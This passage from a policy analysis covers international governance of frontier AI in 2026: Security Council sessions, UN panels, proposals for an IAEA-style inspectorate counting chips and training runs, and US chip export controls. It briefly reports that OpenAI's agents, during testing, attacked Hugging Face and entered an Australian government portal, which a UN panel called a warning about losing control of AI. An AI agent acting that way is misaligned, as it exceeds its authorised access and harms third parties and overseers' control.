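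With this resolution, the fifteen governments on the Security Council made law for all 191 countries then in the UN, without waiting for anyone to ratify a treaty. But the five permanent members gave up very little, since they kept their own nuclear weapons and none of them wanted terrorists to have any. Even so, the resolution took seven months to pass after President George W. Bush first called for it, and the United States had to drop language on intercepting ships to satisfy China.

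Compliance was slow as well. The resolution asked for a first report within six months, but two years later about 60 countries had not sent one. A Council committee reviews the reports and offers help but cannot punish a country that ignores it.

A similar resolution on AI could order every country to make its companies protect model weights, report serious incidents and stop their models from helping people build biological weapons. This would make AI safer without slowing the race. The United States and China might both accept it, since terrorists could otherwise use AI to build such weapons and attack either country.

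The Council could do more if the United States and China first agreed to slow down. Companies might then try to move their training to a third country, and the Council could order every other government to refuse them. Resolution 1540 is a good model for extending an agreement between the great powers to other countries.

### The session of September 23, 2026

France held the Council's rotating presidency in September 2026 and used it to call a high-level meeting on AI and international security. The Council had first discussed AI in 2023, but *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes this meeting as the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable models, including the loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI makes it easier to obtain expertise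 useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. The veto does not apply to procedural matters such as the agenda, so neither Washington nor Beijing could have stopped the discussion alone.

Xinhua lists four invited speakers: Altman, Amodei, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI. Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* had said two Chinese companies were also expected to brief the Council, but neither is on Xinhua's list.

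Amodei made the most specific requests. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), he suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted better ways to evaluate models and common global standards for testing them. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that he called for international reporting of serious safety incidents. Altman mostly argued for democratic control, saying that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions.

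None of these measures would limit training. The ban on AI-assisted biological weapons would also partly repeat existing law. A 1972 treaty already prohibits most governments from making such weapons by any method, and Resolution 1540 requires every government to outlaw them for private groups. A new agreement would matter mainly if it made developers responsible for what their models help people do.

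OpenAI's agents had attacked Delangue's company, Hugging Face, in July. He wanted stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, but he warned against "fear-based narratives" and thought the biggest danger was powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and countries. He also said that Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American ones had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

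Bengio addressed the race most directly. In Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, he rejects the companies' claim that they are trapped in it, saying that "the race is not a law of nature". He is right that companies can choose to slow down, as Anthropic did two months later. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a company that slows down alone ends up worse off, which is why Bengio also asked governments for binding international rules.

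The five permanent members gave very different answers. The British position below comes from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the American and Chinese positions mostly from dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, and the French and Russian positions from Xinhua.

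| Permanent member | Position at the meeting |
|---|---|
| France | AI should advance no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks, and countries should write common rules within the UN |
| Britain | Governments need rigorous tests of frontier models, a view into the companies, and a single set of global principles and standards |
| United States | Rapid progress is no reason to pause or to create new global structures |
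| China | Countries should cooperate more and promote open-source AI, and major powers should stop using technology monopolies to keep their lead |
| Russia | Each country should decide on its own controls, and governments should conduct any international talks by consensus |

France came closest to asking for pacing. Russia's demand for consensus would make a deal even harder to reach than it is under the Charter, because it could let any of the 193 member states block an agreement, rather than only the five permanent members of the Security Council.

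The United States would almost certainly veto any binding limit on AI while Trump is president. He told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the UN should share best practices to help countries build their own expertise.

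China's vote is harder to predict. Beijing supports the UN as the main channel for governing AI, but its ambassador, Fu Cong, did not offer to limit China's own AI training. His complaint about monopolies suggests China would want relief from American chip controls in return. As long as Washington rejects every limit, Beijing can praise the UN without showing how it would vote.

The Council does not seem to have adopted anything. The meeting was a briefing, and none of the reports on it mention a vote, a resolution or an agreed statement.

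### The General Assembly's Panel and Dialogue

The General Assembly has done more than the Council to build institutions. In August 2025 it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss how to respond. Neither can order a country or company to do anything.

The Panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them for three years from February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). The American delegate called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence." Ukraine abstained because it believed the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian state institutions.

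The Panel must publish an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, based on existing research. It presented its first report in 2026 and later published a brief on misbehaving AI agents that covered the attack on Hugging Face. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* quotes the Panel calling the attack "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI. The Panel cannot demand a company's logs or enter its data centers, so it relies on what companies, evaluators and governments choose to share.

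The first Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, with co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, counted more than 4,000 participants from 170 countries. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives lower figures of over 3,000 participants and 163 countries. By either count, more than four-fifths of the UN's members attended.

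The Dialogue covers only civilian AI, so a frontier model built for an army is outside its scope. Not all of its leaders want to slow the race. Tammsaar called the risks very real but said governments should not "stop the innovation".

On December 15, 2026, the Assembly is due to hold an informal meeting of all its members on responsible AI. According to Biometric Update, the meeting is meant to build political support for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. An informal meeting cannot adopt a resolution, so it can at most show how much support there is for one.

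### Whether these bodies help or delay

Supporters of the Panel and Dialogue can argue that countries will not agree on limits until they agree on the danger. In the game described earlier, agreement on the danger turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Neither the United States nor China is likely to believe the other about the danger, and both have reasons to distrust the companies. A panel with experts from many countries has a better chance of persuading them, although the United States already doubts the panel and voted against it.

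Environmental treaties offer some support for this view. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals responsible. On climate change, the UN's scientific panel began work in 1988, and governments signed a framework convention, a treaty of general principles, in 1992. The first binding limits on emissions took effect only in 2005. The United States never ratified them, and they did not require China to cut anything. Manufacturers could replace ozone-damaging chemicals fairly cheaply, but economies depended on fossil fuels. A limit on frontier AI looks more like the climate case, because the companies and governments in the race expect enormous gains from continuing.

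The Assembly can also start negotiations on binding rules. Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards in September, and by November 23, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration asking for an Assembly resolution to begin the talks. Other leaders want the UN to explore creating a new agency that could verify compliance. A convention would bind only the countries that joined it, and the Assembly could not make the United States or China join.

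Critics say all this is too slow. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the creation of the Panel and Dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that recent events were unlikely to materially change anything at the UN in the short run. The Assembly will not review the two bodies until 2027 or 2028, when it may strengthen them. If first place on Epoch AI's index keeps changing hands at the rate it has since February 2024, it will do so five or six times between the first Dialogue and the second.

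A government that does not want to regulate its own companies can also use a slow process as an excuse, saying that it is waiting for a global framework. Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, told governments at the Geneva meeting not to wait for all 193 members to agree before protecting children from AI. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, expects global regulation to take years and favors setting up emergency channels first.

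There is little sign so far that the UN has held anyone back from regulating AI. The Trump administration rejects limits for its own reasons, and the EU began enforcing its AI Act without waiting for the Dialogue. The more serious problem is that the UN has no power over the participants in the race. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a few AI companies and their home governments could slow it down.

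Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, would leave most rules to national governments and have the UN handle tasks that cross borders, such as monitoring AI incidents. This division is sensible. Most countries have no hotline to Washington, so a shared record of incidents like the one in Australia would help them and give the Panel better evidence.

### What existing international law requires

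No treaty deals specifically with the most dangerous AI models, but governments already have some duties to control them. Just Security argues that most rules of international law are general enough to cover new technology. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has held that the prohibition on the use of force and the laws of war apply to every kind of weapon, so they still apply when an army lets software choose its targets.

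Human rights law may require governments to regulate AI companies. Silja Vöneky, a professor of international law at Freiburg, says in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky* that states must protect the right to life as well as avoid violating it. In her view, they must so reduce massive risks even when their probability is low or unclear. The main global treaty on the right to life, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, binds the United States but not China, which signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

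In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the court said that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. It held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, because Albania must have known of the mines and gave no warning. The American government may not have known in advance that OpenAI's agents would enter an Australian portal, but it would find it harder to claim ignorance after another such attack.

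In July 2025 the court applied a related duty to climate change, advising that a country can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions. A lawyer could make a similar argument about AI companies, although the court was dealing with a harm that scientists have measured for decades.

These duties require reasonable care, not a guarantee that nothing goes wrong. Mandatory safety tests, secure test environments and prompt incident reports might be enough to meet them. A court could derive a duty to stop training only if it found that no lesser safeguard was adequate, and the experts disagree about that. Vöneky also points out that the law does not settle whether the company, the state or both would pay if a model caused massive damage across borders.

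A country that wanted to sue the United States or China at the International Court of Justice would struggle to get a hearing, because the court can decide a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. Even a victory might not help. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbors. Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

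The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on what governments must do about dangerous AI, and no country could veto the request. The court took about 28 months to deliver its advisory opinion on climate change, which was not binding. An opinion on AI would probably come too late to affect the next few generations of models, but it could give national courts and treaty negotiators a common statement of the law. Vöneky believes that lawyers could turn almost any agreed red line into rules with few loopholes, but that the political will to agree on one is missing.

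## An international AI agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate

If governments ever agreed on a red line for AI, someone would have to check that they respected it, and the UN has no inspectors who could. In September 2026 a group of national leaders asked UN members to explore creating an institution to do this. One leader compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The IAEA has caught several countries breaking the rules. But it has never had to restrain the countries winning the nuclear arms race, and an AI agency would have to restrain the United States and China.

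### What the leaders asked for

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the appeal in New York on September 21, two days before the Security Council met on AI. The text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety procedures, with mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
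2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification, and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The third request is cautious. An institution that "enables" verification might never send out an inspector, and when a model crossed a threshold, governments would be required only to meet. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out that the appeal also does not call outright for a slowdown. Tests before release would have come too late to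 prevent this year's accidents, which according to Biometric Update all happened during testing, before the systems reached customers.

The first 22 signatures came from leaders of 20 countries and from Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland (which signed twice), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* later put the number at more than 30.

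The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when Stanciuc wrote. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that some of them may prefer to lead their own initiative. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker an agreement through the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027.

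France launched the "Paris call for AI safety and security" in November. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, and that nobody has explained how the promises would be enforced. However, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the leaders of Britain and Japan joined the video talks behind the declaration.

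The idea of an agency has other influential supporters. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to explore it, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Regroup Playbook reports that Amodei backed a "global standards body" over the summer and that Bill Gates called for a new global organization for AI. Amodei also told the Security Council that governments need to be able to check whether others are keeping their commitments. Of these requests, this is the closest to what the IAEA does. Støre also drew a comparison with the IAEA in Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

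### How nuclear inspectors work

The IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957. Most countries have since promised, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections to prove that they are keeping the promise. The inspections work as follows:

1. The country declares all its nuclear material and the places where it keeps or uses it.
2. Inspectors visit these places, count fuel rods, weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples.
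3. They seal containers and install cameras, so that they don't have to measure everything again on each visit.
4. They compare the amount of material they find with the amount that the records say should be there.
5. If the agency cannot resolve a discrepancy, it reports to its board of 35 countries, which can find the country in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council.

The fourth step is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships 880 kg. It should have 220 kg left. If inspectors find only 211 kg, 9 kg is missing. That is more than a *significant quantity*, the IAEA's term for the approximate amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. For plutonium that is ready to use, the agency tries to detect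 the loss of a significant quantity within about a month.

Accounting for plutonium is difficult at large plants. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% measurement error there would amount to 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors at large plants rely heavily on seals and cameras as well as measurements.

Checking a country's records also cannot reveal a site that it never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons program while they were routinely visiting its declared sites. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. More than 140 countries have accepted it. This history fits the argument in Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*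 (2026) that rapid progress on global AI rules may require a crisis.

### From the Baruch Plan to the Iran agreement

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Its negotiator, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining. No country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The United States would have surrendered its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither gave way, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

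The United States and China would probably have the same argument over AI. The United States would want inspectors in Chinese data centers before it slowed its own companies, while China would want the Americans to slow down first, because freezing both sides at once would preserve the American lead.

The NPT succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed because it required much less of the strongest countries. The five that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons and promised only to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for this promise and for help with civilian nuclear power. The world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads when countries began signing the treaty in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986. Later cuts came mainly through separate agreements between Washington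 and Moscow.

An AI treaty copied faithfully from the NPT would therefore exempt the United States and China. Inspectors would visit data centers in Norway and Singapore, while OpenAI and DeepSeek would continue their work without inspection. Such a treaty could still be useful if the two countries had already agreed to slow down and wanted to keep others from overtaking them, but it would not stop the race between them.

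Inspections did not stop North Korea from leaving the NPT and testing a bomb. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found from samples that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. A deal with the United States froze the program in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea gave one day, claiming that it had already served the rest during an earlier threat to leave. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council in February. The Council imposed no sanctions over the nuclear program until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

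The governments behind the inspectors failed in North Korea's case, even though the inspectors did their job. A similar exit clause would be even more dangerous in an AI treaty. North Korea needed months to extract plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods, but a country that left an AI treaty with its data centers intact could start a training run the treaty had forbidden the same day. If it had kept buying chips as a member, it could leave in a stronger position than when it joined.

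The 2015 Iran nuclear agreement dealt with this problem. Iran promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years, far below the roughly 90% typical of weapons, and to keep no more than 300 kg of the enriched material. It also removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Under these limits, Iran would need about a year, instead of two or three months, to produce enough material for one bomb if it broke the deal, which gave other countries time to respond.

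The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States left anyway in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on June 12. Israel attacked the next day, American bombers joined in on June 22, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer verify where the uranium was. The three countries fought again in 2026.

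The 2015 agreement with Iran let any of the countries that had negotiated it with Iran bring back the old UN sanctions, without the risk of a veto in the Security Council. This clause worked as intended when Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025. An AI treaty could include a similar clause, but the permanent members accepted this one for use against Iran, not against themselves. The greater difficulty is that a change of president was enough to take the United States out of an agreement that inspectors said was working. China would have good reason to ask whether an American promise to slow AI development would last beyond the next election.

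### Counting chips instead of uranium

Inspectors need something to count. For AI, the best candidates are the chips, the electricity they use and the buildings that house them.

| | Nuclear material | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors could count | Plutonium and uranium | Advanced chips, power use and large data centers |
| Amount that sets off an alarm | 8 kg of plutonium | A compute threshold, such as 10^25 operations |
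| Whether that amount changes | Hardly at all | It falls as training methods improve |
| Copying | Impossible | Anyone who has the weights can copy them |
| Traces of a secret project | Radioactive particles that can last for years | Purchase records and computer logs, which the owner may delete |

Chips are in some ways easier to track than plutonium. They come in whole units with serial numbers, and only a few companies can make the best ones. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, and satellites can photograph its cooling equipment. But a cluster of 10,000 needs only about a tenth of that power and could sit inside an ordinary commercial data center.

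The threshold for raising an alarm is much harder to set for AI than for plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as dangerous in 2036 as it is now, but the compute needed to train a dangerous model can fall. By the earlier calculation, 10,000 chips would reach the Sanders-Casar threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to one third every year, then after three years an equally capable model would need only a 27th as many operations, and about 370 of the same chips could train it in the same time. The agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspecting ever smaller sites, or accept that more dangerous models would fall below it.

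An agency would have even more trouble with the weights and the *algorithms*, the methods that developers use to train models. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. That fits on a portable drive, and a fast connection could send it abroad in about half an hour. An algorithm may fit in a few pages or in an engineer's memory. A government that gave inspectors its only copy of a dangerous model could not prove that no others existed.

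American law is another obstacle to controlling algorithms. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment's protection of free speech likely covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. It considers government classification of AI research a classic *prior restraint*, a ban imposed before publication. American courts rarely allow such bans. The United States could therefore probably promise to let an agency control weights, but it would struggle to keep a promise to stop its researchers from publishing better training methods.

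Wallsten (2026) doubts the whole approach because of these differences. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, his paper for the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that AI's "nearly free proliferation" does not fit templates designed for other dangerous technologies. That is a strong objection to a system that tries to keep finished models from spreading, but a weaker one to a system that monitors large training runs, because the chips for those runs are neither free nor easy to copy.

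Inspectors would need access, but neither Beijing nor Washington wants to open its companies' work to the other. The IAEA has partly solved a similar problem through the Additional Protocol, which lets a country cover equipment or switch off screens to protect commercial secrets, as long as inspectors can still verify what they came to check. AI inspectors could likewise count chips and read electricity meters without seeing any model weights. But to learn whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers, they would need to see records of what the chips had run.

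### Designs for an AI agency

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare three ways to govern AI internationally. A non-proliferation system would keep dangerous AI from spreading beyond the countries that already have it, as the NPT tries to do with nuclear weapons. A verification system would let countries develop AI within limits that others can check. In an international monopoly, only a joint institution would build the most dangerous systems, much as Baruch wanted for atomic energy. They conclude that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible.

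Only verification or a monopoly could stop the race between the United States and China. Verification is more realistic, because a monopoly would require both countries to hand over their most valuable companies' work. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), published in the online journal Just Security in November, makes the most recent case for verification. It argues that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited.

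Including development matters because most of the promises companies and governments made in 2026 concern finished models. An agency that followed this approach could require companies to declare large training runs in advance, just as countries declare their uranium. Auditors would compare the declarations with electricity bills and computer logs. They could detect a company that trained for twice as long as it had declared, but they would have much more trouble finding a data center that a government had never declared, the problem Iraq exposed in 1991.

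Regroup Playbook proposes copying the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) instead. This UN agency, which grew out of a 1944 conference in Chicago, sets safety standards for air travel that national regulators enforce. Regroup Playbook argues that governments tightly restricted nuclear technology from the start, whereas AI, like flying, is already part of daily life. It also says aviation's rules adapted as the industry moved from propeller planes to jets that can land themselves.

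ICAO cannot enforce its standards itself, but if a country's regulator falls short of them, the United States does not let that country's airlines add routes to American airports. This is a good model for the shared market rules that LaForge and Orr propose for middle powers. It is a poor model for slowing AI development, because aviation regulators decide whether a new airliner may carry passengers but don't limit how quickly Boeing can design one.

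An inspectorate also needs somebody to choose the limits it enforces. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly decide how fast AI develops. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the companies and national governments. It would have a better claim than Amodei or Trump to decide how much risk the public should bear, but it would still need those governments' permission to enter a data center.

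Funding the agency would be one of the smaller problems. The IAEA's inspections cost roughly €150 million a year, less than Google's parent company spent on data centers and other capital investment on an average day in 2025. Hiring would be harder, because the agency would have to compete for staff with the companies it inspected.

### What partial control can achieve

Defenders of the nuclear system say critics expect too much of it. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991, after which IAEA inspectors checked its account of the program. Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on its territory. Both countries signed this year's appeal on AI.

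Inspections were only part of the reason. Japan, South Korea and Germany had American protection, and Washington put heavy pressure on allies that considered building a bomb. Still, a country is more likely to give up a weapon if it can see that its neighbors have done the same. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue more broadly that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to lead the agency that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

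Üzümcü's old agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, may be a better precedent than the IAEA. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same ban to every member, including the United States, Russia and China. By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining, and the great powers gave up relatively little because their armies no longer had much use for poison gas. Leaders would find it much harder to give up superintelligence if they thought it would determine the balance of power for the next century.

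The stag hunt from the first section shows how imperfect inspections could help. Suppose the United States puts the chance that China is slowing down at 40%. It will slow down too only if that chance is above 50%, so it races. Now suppose inspectors would catch a secret Chinese project 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they report finding nothing, the American estimate rises to about 63%, and slowing becomes the better choice. Any detection rate above one third would be enough, and the agency would not have to punish anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same report would not change the American decision, because the United States would gain from racing even if it were certain that China had stopped.

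The nuclear system also had more time than an AI agency would. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb, and most other countries would have needed longer. Chinese AI models trail American ones by months. Delaying a third country's first frontier model by five years would be worthwhile, but by then the two leaders might already have built the systems the agency was meant to prevent.

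Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, told a news agency that the negotiations would take too long, lasting years while the companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He would enforce existing European law and anti-hacking laws now, and believes that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end the irresponsible behavior. He has a point about the delay, since the IAEA opened more than three years after President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it, and governments needed another 13 years to bring the NPT into force. But stricter enforcement in Europe and the United States would not reach Chinese companies that operate only at home, and governments can negotiate while they enforce the laws they have.

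The next opportunity may be the Geneva AI Summit in June 2027, where LaForge and Orr want middle powers to press for clear international red lines, according to PYMNTS. Those countries could also start a small agency without waiting for the United States or China. Its inspectors could practice on France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, two AI companies that signed the Paris call, and learn whether they can tell a training run from ordinary customer traffic.

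## Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines

Unlike inspections of Chinese data centers, export controls do not require Beijing's consent. Since October 2022, Washington has required licenses to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It has also persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of their own chipmaking machines. These controls are the main tool either country has used to slow the other's AI development, but they do not limit what American companies may train.

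### Who makes an AI chip

Nvidia, based in California, designs most of the leading AI chips but has no factories. TSMC manufactures them, mostly in Taiwan. To print the finest patterns on a chip, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML depends on the German company Zeiss for the mirrors that guide the light.

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 for the deep ultraviolet (DUV) light in the best older machines. A factory without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors, so more chips come out faulty. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes Huawei's AI chips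 this way.

| Step | Main suppliers | Governments that can block exports |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia | United States |
| Manufacturing them | TSMC | Taiwan, United States |
| High-speed memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands, United States |
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss | Germany |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |

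The United States applies its export controls abroad mainly through the *foreign direct product rule*, which covers some foreign goods made with American technology or equipment. TSMC's factories rely on American tools, so TSMC may need a US license to make an advanced chip for a Chinese designer. ASML builds part of its EUV light source in San Diego, so Washington could threaten to cut it off from American parts if the Netherlands stopped cooperating. But cutting off ASML would soon hurt TSMC and therefore Nvidia.

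### Four years of rules

The October 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded limits on both how fast they calculated and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Training a frontier model requires both kinds of speed, because thousands of chips have to work on it together. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated about as fast but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the Commerce Department rewrote the limits to cover those chips too, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculated much more slowly but was still good at running finished models. The department restricted the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer.

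The United States needed help from allies to control chipmaking machines. The Netherlands had never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and in 2023 it began to require licenses for the best DUV machines as well. Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment the same year. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of the controls, describes both countries as unwilling participants. Chinese chipmakers rushed to buy the machines that were still legal, and China accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales in early 2024.

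President Biden's administration issued its broadest rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, just before he left office. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips and required licenses to export the weights of some closed models. On May 13, 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. According to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025), the Commerce Department also warned companies that day that they might need a license to supply chips for training Chinese models with military-intelligence uses. It added that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law, because Huawei had obtained them in violation of the controls.

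The department did not formally repeal the Diffusion Rule until November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the repeal also removed the control on model weights, which gave the department a more explicit power over models than the one it had used against Anthropic in June.

### The licensed sale of H200 chips

The H200 is an older Nvidia chip that Chinese chips still cannot match. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers, and in January the department began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the terms. Sales to China may not reduce the supply for American customers or exceed half of what the exporter ships to them. Chinese buyers must follow compliance procedures, and independent laboratories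 in the United States must test the chips. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing, and they incur a 25% tariff when they do.

Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing let few of the chips in. About 600,000 were in Hong Kong in early November, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. In July, Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese chips for running finished models.

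Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, too few to make up most of the Hong Kong stockpile. On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped the shipments. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

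The policy survived the Shenzhen summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the H200 remained the most advanced chip Nvidia could sell to China and that he did not expect a change, according to IBTimes Australia's *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. Chinese companies can also buy weaker chips that comply with the rules. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of one such Nvidia graphics card, at a total list price of over $35 billion. These cards will mostly help the companies serve customers, because weaker chips are poorly suited to training frontier models.

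### Rented and smuggled chips

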